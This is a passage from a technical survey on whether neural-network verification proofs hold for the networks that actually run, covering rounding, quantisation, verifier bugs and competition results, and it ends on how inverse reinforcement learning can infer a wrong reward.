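| Weights removed | Faster without retraining | Faster with retraining (its time not counted) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67.5% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| 80% | 89.4% | 90.0% |
| 90% | 92.5% | 96.3% |
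| 95% | 83.8% | 93.8% |

When retraining time is included, the direct search is generally faster, so the practical choice is to skip retraining. At the highest pruning rate, successful searches were much shorter, but more searches ran out of time without finding anything.

Without retraining, some of the pruned copies classified images hardly better than random guessing. They still supplied useful candidate adversarial inputs, because the method accepts a candidate only if the original network misclassifies it. But if such a copy has no adversarial input near an image, that is no reason to think the original has none.

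A proof that a pruned copy of a network is safe may not hold for the original. Suppose a controller outputs y = x₁ + 0.1x₂, with x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 20, and the safe limit for y is 2. Pruning the smallest weight removes the second term, so the copy's output never exceeds 1 and a solver can prove it safe. But the original's output can reach 3, because the small weight multiplies an input as large as 20.

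Pham and colleagues call their method a heuristic and claim no proofs for it. They expect most searches to reach the time limit before the solver has covered even the copy of the network.

If engineers prune a network before installing it, a proof about the pruned version covers the network that runs, apart from rounding. Pham and colleagues cite one study in which removing about 20% of the weights made the optimisation problem much faster to solve, and two in which removing whole units gave comparable networks that were easier to verify. Engineers have to measure accuracy again after pruning, separately for each class, because pruning can harm some classes more than others.

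### How much discrepancy a proof can absorb

The margin rule can sometimes rescue a proof about a different version. Suppose a solver proves that the pruned network's output always stays at least 0.3 below the limit. If the original's output never differs from it by more than 0.2, the original stays at least 0.1 below the limit and is safe. If the two could differ by 0.5, the original might exceed the limit by 0.2, and the proof settles nothing. (In the controller example the margin was 1 and the discrepancy was 2.)

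A classifier's margin is the winning class's score minus another class's score, so errors in both scores can shrink it. If each score can be off by 0.2, the margin can shrink by 0.4.

Test data can't establish how far the two versions differ, so engineers have to calculate a bound, for example by working through the network layer by layer. Removing a connection of weight w from a unit whose output never exceeds U changes the next sum by at most |w|·U. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, and each later connection multiplies it by at most the absolute value of its weight, so engineers can carry the errors forward and add them up at the output.

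This can be far too pessimistic. Consider again the two hidden units that compute x and 1 − x, with x between 0 and 1, and suppose pruning removes a connection of weight 0.2 from each of them to the output. Bounding the effect of each removal separately gives a total discrepancy of up to 0.4, which is too much for a margin of 0.3. But the two units always sum to 1, so the original and pruned outputs differ by exactly 0.2, and the proof still holds.

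A solver can find the largest discrepancy exactly if one MILP encodes both networks, gives them the same input and maximises the difference between their outputs. That MILP includes the whole original network, which was already too large for the solver, so this approach is mainly useful when one bound on the discrepancy will serve for many properties. Specialised methods, known as differential verification, also bound the difference between a network and its pruned or quantised version. According to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, these methods assume that both versions run in exact arithmetic.

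### Networks stored as small integers

A quantised network stores its weights, and usually its intermediate results, as whole-number multiples of a fixed step. With 8 bits there are only 256 possible values. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, notes that lower precision greatly improves performance but often reduces accuracy considerably.

Quantisation can make a safe network unsafe, and it can also do the reverse. Here are two one-layer networks with inputs between 0 and 1, a limit of 1.2, and weights rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.5:

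| Original network | Largest output | Verdict | Quantised network | Largest output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.3x₃ | 0.9 | Safe | 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ | 1.5 | Unsafe |
| 0.7x₁ + 0.7x₂ | 1.4 | Unsafe | 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 1.0 | Safe |

Real quantisation steps are much smaller than 0.5, but a unit in a real network may add up thousands of rounded terms. The first network had a margin of 0.3, and rounding moved its output by up to 0.6, so the proof would have failed the margin rule.

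The more direct solution is to verify the quantised network itself. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, encode the arithmetic of such a network bit for bit. Integer arithmetic suits a MILP well, because a few linear constraints can describe the rounding exactly. Suppose the hardware divides a whole number p by 4 and rounds down. If q is a whole-number variable, the constraints

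4q ≤ p ≤ 4q + 3

leave only the correct result. For p = 23 they require q to be at most 5.75 and at least 5, so q is 5. Earlier tools for quantised networks used SMT solvers that reason about individual bits. On most benchmarks the MILP encoding settled significantly more questions than these tools did, and it was about ten times as fast on the questions that both could settle.

A binarised network is the extreme case, with every weight and hidden output either −1 or 1. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) uses integer programming to verify such networks. It compares its method with an earlier one that is good at finding successful attacks but cannot prove that an input is safe. The new method works through the layers from the input forwards, and its strength is proving robustness.

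### The same weights with different rounding

Even if engineers install the verified weights without pruning or quantising them, the running network can still differ from the verified one, because floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions, and software libraries add in different orders.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether this matters for ordinary trained networks. They trained two small image classifiers to be robust, one on handwritten digits and one on colour photographs, and checked them with the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. For each classifier, they picked 32 images that the verifier had certified as robust and looked for errors in five implementations of the same network. The implementations differed only in how PyTorch computed the convolutions (the layers that slide a small filter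 across the image).

Most images pass verification by a wide enough margin that rounding can't change the result. Jia and Rinard therefore darkened each image until it barely passed. They used the verifier to find the input closest to being misclassified within the permitted range around the darkened image, then made tiny random changes to that input until the running network misclassified it. Every such input contradicts the verifier's proof that the range contained no misclassified input.

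| Implementation | Digits, out of 32 | Photographs, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

Jia and Rinard succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, and against every implementation. The Winograd method, which saves time but produces larger rounding errors, accounts for 32 of the 82. They attribute their failure in the other 238 cases to solver timeouts, which left the search too far from the boundary, and to differences in arithmetic between the verifier and the implementation, so those cases aren't evidence of safety. In 18 cases they didn't need the random changes, because the running network already misclassified the verifier's worst input.

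The experiment doesn't separate the effects of rounding in the network from those of rounding in the solver, and either could have caused a particular false proof. It is also a search for the worst case, so 82 in 320 is not the rate at which users would encounter false proofs.

Jia and Rinard reject the fix of verifying a slightly larger range than necessary, such as changes of up to 0.1 per pixel when the claim is about 0.09999, because nobody has shown that the extra room is enough. An attacker who controls the weights can also rescale the network's scores to enlarge the effect of rounding.

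Loose bounds give a verifier some accidental protection against false proofs. CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses bound propagation, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones, so it produced no false proofs there. But Jia and Rinard constructed a network for which CROWN did produce a false proof.

### Sound for the ideal network or for the running one?

A verifier can round every bound outwards, as directed rounding does, and still be wrong about the running network. *No Soundness in the Real World*, by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, distinguishes two guarantees that people often treat as one. A verifier is sound for the theoretical network if its bounds contain the output in exact arithmetic, and sound for the deployed network if they contain whatever the machine computes.

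Szász gives an example in which a program adds 2⁵³, 1 and 1. The exact sum is 2⁵³ + 2.

| Order of addition | Result in 64-bit arithmetic | Bounds from directed rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

Both sets of bounds contain the exact sum, so both are sound for the theoretical network. But if the verifier adds in the second order and the machine in the first, the machine's result lies outside the verifier's bounds. To be sound for the machine, a verifier has to use the machine's order for every sum or allow for every order that might occur. On a GPU the order can change from one run to the next.

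To test existing tools, the team built networks that behave well in the verifier's environment but misbehave in one that uses a different precision or order of additions. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. As with Zombori and colleagues' networks, this matters most when the network's supplier can't be trusted. The result doesn't show how often an honestly trained network would cause the same failure.

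In February 2026, Szász described two new verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that account for changes in the order of addition. According to Szász, no other approach could bound the effect of these hidden behaviours. The work was then awaiting publication.

Engineers can also remove the variation itself. *TAO* (2025) mentions software libraries that always add in the same order, but these are noticeably slower and take more engineering effort. It instead proposes checking individual runs without changing the hardware. The check accepts a result if every operation stays within a tolerance that combines worst-case rounding bounds with errors measured in practice, and it narrows any dispute to a single operation, which takes little computation to recheck. This can show that somebody ran the right network on a given input, but it can't supply the discrepancy that the margin rule needs,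 because a high percentile of measured errors may still lie below the worst case.

Jia and Rinard suggest a cleaner solution, quantisation, which limits the intermediate values and the weights to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are 1/8 and 1/16, every exact sum of products is a multiple of 1/128, or about 0.0078. If no implementation is wrong by more than 0.003, rounding each sum to the nearest multiple of 1/128 recovers the exact value on every machine, so the verifier and the hardware compute the same function.

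### Charging the proof for rounding

If a network stays in floating-point arithmetic, the verifier can subtract the worst possible rounding error from the margin. Toby Murray does this in a 2026 paper on Lipschitz-based certification.

The basic method uses a Lipschitz constant L, a number that limits how fast the network's output can change. If an input moves by at most ε, the winning class's lead over any other class shrinks by at most L·ε. The input is therefore robust if the winning class leads every other class by more than L·ε. Checking this takes milliseconds, but L is valid only in exact arithmetic. In floating-point arithmetic, rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount, however small the change in the input.

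L usually overstates how fast the lead can shrink, which might have been enough to offset the rounding errors. Murray tested this on three image classifiers, using a certifier that Murray and two colleagues had formally proved correct for exact arithmetic. With 32-bit arithmetic, the certifier issued false certificates for all three, but only for changes of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002, measured as the overall distance between two images. With 16-bit arithmetic, it issued them for changes of up to about 0.009. At the distances people normally certify, between 0.14 and 0.3, a search of the certified test images found no false certificates.

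Murray then changed the weights so that large intermediate values cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors on a real machine. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, the search found an image within the certified distance that the running network classified differently. It found such images for 204 (2.5%) of the clothing classifier's certified images and 370 (7.9%) of the photograph classifier's.

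Murray's corrected check requires

lead computed at x − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the lead at x, and E₂ bounds it for every other input within distance ε. Both are necessary because the argument goes from the machine's result at x to the exact result at x, then to the exact result at the changed input, then to the machine's result there. If the computed lead is 1, L·ε is 0.6 and each error bound is 0.1, subtracting all three from the lead leaves 0.2, so the input passes. If each error bound is 0.25, the result is −0.1 and the check fails.

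The error bounds build up layer by layer. If D is the largest error that can enter a layer, the error leaving it is at most αD + β, where α is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply an incoming error and β is the rounding error the layer adds. The formula for β holds for every order of addition, so the check also covers machines that add in different orders.

The table shows the share of test inputs that each version of the check certified. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measurements to tighten the error bounds. The tightened bounds are still valid.

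| Data | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Letters and digits, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Letters and digits, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The corrected check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. It caused only small losses except on the photographs. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and a photograph is about 207 times as large as the change the network has to withstand, compared with 35 times for the letters and digits. The size of the network doesn't explain the difference, since the 62-class network has the same hidden layers as the photograph network and lost only 1.16 percentage points.

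The check certified nothing at 16-bit precision. It also certified nothing for the networks with altered weights, which is sensible because their rounding errors are much larger than their scores.

The guarantee covers only networks made of plain layers with ReLUs or similarly simple activations, and it assumes standard floating-point rules. Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, departs from those rules in 32-bit arithmetic by replacing extremely small numbers with zero. The experiments therefore used different software, though the paper shows how to enlarge the error terms to cover TensorFlow's behaviour. A proof checker has confirmed the main theory, but not that extension or the Python program that applies the theory.

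### Verifying the code that runs

Software verifiers, which prove properties of program code, can check a network's actual instructions, including the rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows why this could be useful. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit C code, however, it gives 0.9375 for an input of 15 and about 0.93749994 for an input very slightly above 15, so a proof that relied on the function never decreasing would be wrong about that code.

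The team wrote 912 test problems in C, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and ran eight verifiers on each for up to 15 minutes.

| Verifier | Correct | False alarm | False proof | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
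| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

When the tools reached a verdict, it was wrong 22% of the time, but 215 of the 225 errors were false alarms. Many of CBMC's false alarms seem to come from functions such as tanh, whose code the tool doesn't have. CBMC allows these functions to return almost any number, a relaxation that makes it report violations that don't exist. When the team supplied code for these functions from a standard library, CBMC's false alarms fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5.

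PeSCo produced all ten false proofs, which were among its 34 "safe" verdicts. With the extra library code, the number of false proofs rose to 27. So a tool that models the machine's arithmetic in detail can still produce false proofs about it.

Network size is the other obstacle. Most of the tools solved problems about individual layers and functions but almost none about complete networks. Of the 296 problems about networks that control simulated machines, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven tools solved none.

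Some of the test problems came from the network verification competition, so the team had to translate those networks into C. Competitors had found counterexamples for 208 of these problems, and the team reran the counterexamples on the C versions. For two problems, none of the counterexamples still worked, so the team dropped them. The problems that competitors had declared safe had no counterexamples to rerun, so the team had to trust those verdicts.

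A MILP can also account for rounding. The encoding lets each intermediate result take any value in a small interval that is certain to contain the rounded result, instead of fixing it at its exact value. This is a relaxation, so a proof covers the running network as long as the intervals are wide enough for its arithmetic. Murray describes one such verifier, FMIPVerify, which Yang and colleagues published in 2024. They tested it on images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

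## How often do network verifiers declare false properties proved?

Even when the verified network is exactly the one that runs, a bug in the verifier can make the proof false. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often this happens. In the 2026 verification competition, about 0.7% of the verdicts from 12 of the 13 tools counted as wrong, but that figure includes failed counterexamples and leaves out false proofs that nobody exposed. On a benchmark built to expose false proofs, three of the four tested verifiers produced them on roughly 2% to 14% of the questions.

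### Why false proofs stay hidden

People discover a false proof only if somebody finds an input that breaks the property. Often nobody can find one for the hardest questions, because attacks fail and most tools run out of time.

In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every question in a competition benchmark of vision transformers, which are networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. The team behind another verifier, α,β-CROWN, had built the benchmark and, to keep it hard, removed questions on which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a violation. No competitor had a counterexample to Marabou's results. According to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou used.

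The benchmark is still in use. In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved the properties in 125 of its 200 questions, and no tool found a violation in any of them. Those proofs may well be right, but the competition can't check them, and the α,β-CROWN team warns that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

### Scoring without an answer key

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring system meant to discourage guessing. A correct verdict earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores zero. If every error were detected, a tool with an error rate of p would average 10(1 − p) − 150p points per verdict, so guessing would score better than answering "unknown" only if p were below 6.25%. But a false proof that nobody contradicts earns 10 points, the same as a correct verdict. If only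 half the errors were detected, guessing would score better up to an error rate of 12.5%.

The organisers scored the main track twice. The first time, a counterexample overturned an opposing proof only if it strictly broke the property when they replayed it. The second time, they also accepted counterexamples that fell short of breaking the property by up to one millionth. They added this tolerance because rounding made some counterexamples break the property on one machine but not on another, a problem they hadn't seen in earlier competitions.

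| Tool | Solved, no tolerance | Incorrect, no tolerance | Solved, tolerance of one millionth | Incorrect, tolerance of one millionth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 2,575 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 2,425 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2,090 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 1,854 | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 1,596 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 1,057 | 437 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 1,082 | 19 |

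The "incorrect" counts don't measure false proofs alone, because they include reported violations without a valid counterexample. The difference between the two scorings is more informative because each tool had the same number of accepted violations under both, so every verdict that changed from correct to incorrect was a claim of safety.

SobolBox, which infers safety from sampled outputs, accounts for most of the change. NNV's 19 errors all came from a benchmark of 200 questions about photograph classifiers. Under the strict scoring, NNV got credit there for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 violations. Those total 219 verdicts on 200 questions, so the organisers accepted both a proof and a violation on at least 19 of them. NNV's developers say that one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees. This might explain the errors, but the developers don't say which method NNV used on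 this benchmark.

The organisers also accepted contradictory results on a sentence-classifier benchmark with 1,080 questions. They credited α,β-CROWN with 433 proofs and 647 violations, which together cover every question, but credited SobolBox with 795 proofs. At least 362 of SobolBox's proofs contradict violations the organisers had accepted.

### The 2026 results

Ladner and colleagues explain how two tools can reach opposite verdicts on a property and both be right. If the organisers loosen the property slightly when checking counterexamples, one tool may prove the original property while another finds a counterexample only to the loosened version.

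The organisers changed the rule for 2026. A counterexample's input must lie exactly within the permitted range, and the organisers run it through the network in one fixed software environment on a CPU. If the output strictly breaks the property, the counterexample overturns any opposing proof. If the output falls short of breaking it by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample earns its 10 points, but so does a tool that claimed a proof. The rule makes borderline results reproducible, but it doesn't settle which verdict is right in exact arithmetic, because the fixed environment also rounds.

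These are the results for the main track:

| Tool | Solved | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| n2v | 1,677 | 0 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

Agate's 955 errors are weak evidence of false proofs. Its developer traced at least part of the problem to a last-minute bug that garbled the tool's counterexamples, and the organisers accepted none of the violations it reported. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, where other tools found 47 violations, Agate had 46 incorrect results and 85 accepted proofs.

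Excluding Agate, the tools had 24,126 verdicts accepted and 180 rejected, a rejection rate of 0.7%. NeuralSAT and nnenum account for 152 of the 180. The errors also cluster by benchmark. All 94 of NeuralSAT's came from ten of the 24 benchmarks, and seven of ACT's ten came from one. Bugs that affect a particular kind of network or property would produce this pattern. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to any single verdict, since a tool may be right on thousands of ordinary networks but wrong on nearly every network with an unusual layer.

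SuperSimple's 14 errors show that a program can go wrong even when its method is sound. In theory, the method can't declare a false property proved. Either the code or a library it uses has a bug, or the program's attack returned counterexamples that failed the replay. The published count doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

### Benchmarks with known answers

One way to test verifiers when the correct answers are unavailable is to build problems whose answers are known in advance. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark starts from 100 random logic formulas, half of which are satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false values makes them true. Manino turns each formula into a network with one input per variable. The first output reaches 1 when the inputs make the formula true, and the second is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. An input can therefore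 produce a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0 only if the formula is satisfiable.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA were correct on all 100 questions, while SobolBox returned 33 incorrect results. But the networks tested have a single hidden layer of ReLUs, so they exercise only a small part of a verifier's code.

SoundnessBench covers more kinds of network. Zhou and colleagues train each network to contain mistakes that only they know about. They start with 20 random points with random labels. For ten of the points, they pick a nearby input and train the network to misclassify it, changing every coordinate by at least 98% of the permitted amount. The other ten points have no planted mistake, so a developer can't assume that every property is false.

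Training must make the network misclassify the planted inputs but classify everything else near the 20 points correctly, and these goals conflict. If the planted mistakes are too obvious, an attack finds them and the verifier never attempts a proof. So training stops increasing the wrong class's lead once it reaches 0.01. Training also includes the inputs that attacks found in the last 300 rounds, because using only the latest ones tended to undo earlier progress.

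Zhou and colleagues then attacked the finished networks with two strong methods, one of which used 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. They kept only the 206 of 260 planted counterexamples that survived both attacks, spread over 25 of the 26 networks. On the two networks where they measured it, the average distance from a planted input to the nearest correctly classified input was 0.00026 and 0.00073, while the permitted changes were 0.5 and 0.2, respectively.

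They gave four verifiers 100 seconds per question. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each ran in two modes, one that splits the problem by whether units are on or off and one that splits the input range. The table shows how many false proofs each tool issued, with the unit-splitting mode first:

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou, 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs, changes up to 0.2 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
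| Average pooling, 25 inputs, changes up to 0.5 | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| The other 21 networks | 166 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Total | 206 | 10 / 7 | 10 / 4 | 29 |

Over the whole benchmark, α,β-CROWN had false-proof rates of 4.9% and 3.4%, NeuralSAT had rates of 4.9% and 1.9%, and the 2023 version of Marabou had a rate of 14.1%. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced no false proofs on the 186 questions they could handle, none of which involved transformers.

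These error rates depend on the mix of networks, because the errors were concentrated in a few kinds. A benchmark with more average pooling would have raised α,β-CROWN's error rate, and one without it would have shown no errors from the tool. A tool can also have a zero error rate because it ran out of time on many questions and so had fewer chances to declare a false property proved. On the simplest convolutional networks, PyRAT proved 25% of the questions without a planted mistake, compared with 45% for α,β-CROWN in its unit-splitting mode.

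Marabou's developers suspect that its errors on the transformers and the tanh network came from the way it worked with Gurobi's quadratic solver, but nobody has established the cause. The 2024 version issued no false proofs for the tanh network and dropped support for these transformers.

The 2025 competition included a version of SoundnessBench with 50 questions, all with a planted counterexample. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 and falsely claimed 12 proofs, while CORA found none and falsely claimed 18. The two tools earned 300 points for these false proofs under the strict scoring. With the tolerance, NeuralSAT's count of incorrect results rose by 12 and CORA's by 18, so the extra errors are probably these same proofs.

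### One bug in two verifiers

An average-pooling layer shrinks an image by sliding a small window across it and replacing the values in the window with their average. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is how far it moves each time. Designers often make the two equal so that the windows don't overlap, but the two can differ.

NeuralSAT calculates its bounds with auto_LiRPA, the same library that α,β-CROWN uses. Zhou and colleagues traced the false proofs on average-pooling networks to this library, which assumed that the stride equals the kernel size. When the two differed, auto_LiRPA returned wrong bounds without warning.

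Such an assumption can produce a false proof. In a small example with four inputs, x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and x₃ and x₄ are fixed at 0. A window of width 2 moves one input at a time (a stride of 1), so its second average is (x₂ + x₃)/2, which can reach 0.5. A verifier that assumes a stride of 2 calculates (x₃ + x₄)/2, which is always 0, and would wrongly report a proof that the second average never exceeds 0.3.

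The bug didn't always change the verdict. On a third average-pooling network with ten hidden counterexamples, neither tool declared a false property proved. So a few correct answers on a new kind of layer don't show that a verifier handles it properly. Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to auto_LiRPA's developers, who fixed the bug, and the fix went into both verifiers.

On the first average-pooling network in the table, both tools gave the same false proof in both modes. A user who had run both tools before the fix might have taken their agreement as strong evidence. If two verifiers each issue a false proof on 1% of questions, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.01%. But if all the errors come from a shared library, both are wrong on the same 1%, and running the second tool catches none of them.

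A user who wants some independent evidence has to check which libraries and solvers the tools rely on, as well as who wrote them. In 2026, SuperSimple also used auto_LiRPA, and α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Bright and Vibecheck all listed Gurobi. Bright's developers wrote their own bound propagation code in a different programming framework, so comparing results with Bright could have revealed an error in auto_LiRPA's code. The comparison would be less likely to reveal an error in a published formula that both used. A disagreement is informative even between tools that share code, because at least one must be wrong about the question as written.

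### Proofs that outsiders can check

A network verifier could write a proof log for a separate program to check, as a MILP solver can. Gokavarapu proposes a certificate for each bound the verifier tightens, each unit it declares stable, each constraint it adds and each part of the problem it discards.

Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and outputs z = max(0, 2x − 1), and the limit is 1.2. The verifier assumes a violation, z ≥ 1.2, and splits the problem by whether the unit is off or on. For each part, it records how to add up the constraints so that the variables cancel and leave a contradiction:

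| Part | Constraints | Multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit off | z ≤ 0 and −z ≤ −1.2 | 1, 1 | 0 ≤ −1.2 |
| Unit on | z − 2x ≤ −1, x ≤ 1 and −z ≤ −1.2 | 1, 2, 1 | 0 ≤ −0.2 |

In general, if the constraints of a part are Av ≤ b, the certificate is a list of multipliers y with

y ≥ 0, yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0.

The checker tests these three conditions and confirms that the parts together cover the whole problem, as "off" and "on" do here.

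Each certificate can be fairly short. Gokavarapu proves that a part with d variables never needs more than d + 1 nonzero multipliers. An ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 units with two variables each, so d is 610 and a certificate needs at most 611 nonzero multipliers. But a verifier may discard thousands or millions of parts, and a million certificates would contain up to 611 million of these numbers. To keep the log compact, Gokavarapu also proposes writing every constraint in a standard form by clearing fractions and dividing out common factors.

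The method covers networks made of ReLUs and linear layers (including convolutions and average pooling) and properties written as linear inequalities. For a smooth activation such as tanh, it would also need a proof that the straight-line bounds enclose the curve.

Some verifiers already produce proofs. Isac and colleagues published one in 2022, and NeuralSAT's developers have since published their own method. Zhou and colleagues point out that such a method works only with the verifier it was built for, so it can't test the many others. The competition doesn't require proofs of safety yet, but the organisers named requiring them as a long-term goal in 2025 and again in 2026.

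A checked proof would rule out many of the errors in this section but, like a MILP solver's log, it covers only the constraints as written. A checker would catch the average-pooling bug only if it derived the layer's equations from the network file without using the same faulty library as the verifier.

A verifier can also parse the property incorrectly. The competition's original format for writing properties had no precisely defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools differed in what they accepted. In 2026 the organisers introduced a version with a formal grammar and ready-made parsers in several programming languages. That should remove a source of disagreement between tools, though a bug in a shared parser could lead many teams to verify the same wrong property.

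## Can a reward be inferred by exact optimisation and still be wrong?

A network verifier starts from a property that somebody wrote down, whereas a reward-learning program infers the goal, as a reward function, from data such as demonstrations or people's choices between outcomes. Another system then acts on the inferred reward. One version, inverse reinforcement learning, uses an expert's demonstrations. Many versions are linear or quadratic programs, so a solver can prove that it has found the best-fitting reward, even when that reward is far from the expert's own.

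### Writing the problem for a solver

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state of the environment. Let d(s, a) be how often a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by a factor γ per step. The policy's total reward is the sum of d(s, a)·r(s, a) over all states and actions. The frequencies are known for the expert's observed policy and the rewards are unknown, so requiring the expert to earn at least as much as a given alternative policy puts a linear constraint on the rewards.

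There are far too many alternatives to list. Ten states with three actions each already give 59,049 policies. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use a standard shortcut from the theory of linear programming. It adds one variable v(s) per state and requires

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ × (average of v over the next states), for every s and a.

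This makes v an upper bound on what any policy can earn from each state. One more constraint requires the expert's total reward to equal the average of v over the starting states, so the expert reaches the bound. Thirty inequalities and this one equation replace the 59,049 comparisons without any approximation.

Any constant reward, including zero, satisfies all of these constraints. Kim and colleagues point out that a solver may return one of these, depending on its objective or how it breaks ties. Requiring the expert's policy to be the only best one excludes zero. But Vaidyanath, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, notes that rewards arbitrarily close to zero still pass, since dividing a reward by a million doesn't change how it ranks policies.

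Researchers therefore add a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) selects the reward that best separates the expert's policy from the others. Lecture notes from Brown University (2024) describe adding a cap on each reward and a penalty on their total size to that objective. Other versions fix the margin by which the expert's policy must outperform the others and select the smallest reward that achieves it.

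### The tie-break decides what nobody observed

Suppose there are three outcomes, A, B and C, and somebody has chosen A over B. With a margin of 2, the problem is

minimise r(A)² + r(B)² + r(C)²
subject to r(A) − r(B) ≥ 2.

The only optimum gives A, B and C rewards of (1, −1, 0), and a solver can prove it. No constraint mentions C, so the penalty sets its reward to 0, which is higher than B's. Suppose the true rewards are (1, −1, −10). They fit the observed choice just as well, but their squares add up to 102 instead of 2, so the solver rejects them. The optimum is exact, but the penalty used to choose between equally good fits has given C the wrong reward. A system that is later offered B or C picks C and gets −10 instead of −1.

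Checking the learned reward against the data would not reveal this, because it reproduces the observed choice perfectly.

Penalising absolute values instead of squares gives a linear program with infinitely many optima. (2, 0, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, −2, 0) all have a total absolute value of 2, and which one the user sees depends on the solver's internal workings. None of the optima ranks C below B.

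A prior guess at the reward can help. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) reports that the most common objective in inverse optimisation, which infers an optimisation problem's parameters from its solutions, is the distance to an earlier estimate. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (Junca and Leiva, 2025) applies this idea to inverse reinforcement learning. If the guess is (0, 0, −8), the nearest reward that fits is (1, −1, −8), and the system correctly picks B. But it picks B only because of the guess, and a guess of +8 for C would have fitted equally well.

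### Rewards that no amount of data can separate

More observations of A and B would not help with C. Even complete knowledge of an expert's policy can leave the reward open.

Suppose a person in a hallway prefers the left door, which leads to the kitchen, to the right door, which leads to a storeroom. Perhaps being in the kitchen is worth 10 and nothing else matters, so with a discount factor of 0.9, going left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Or perhaps going left is itself worth 9 and the kitchen is worth nothing. Both rewards make left worth 9 and right worth 0, so they predict the same behaviour. If the rooms are swapped, a robot with the first reward goes right, to the kitchen, and a robot with the second goes left, to the storeroom.

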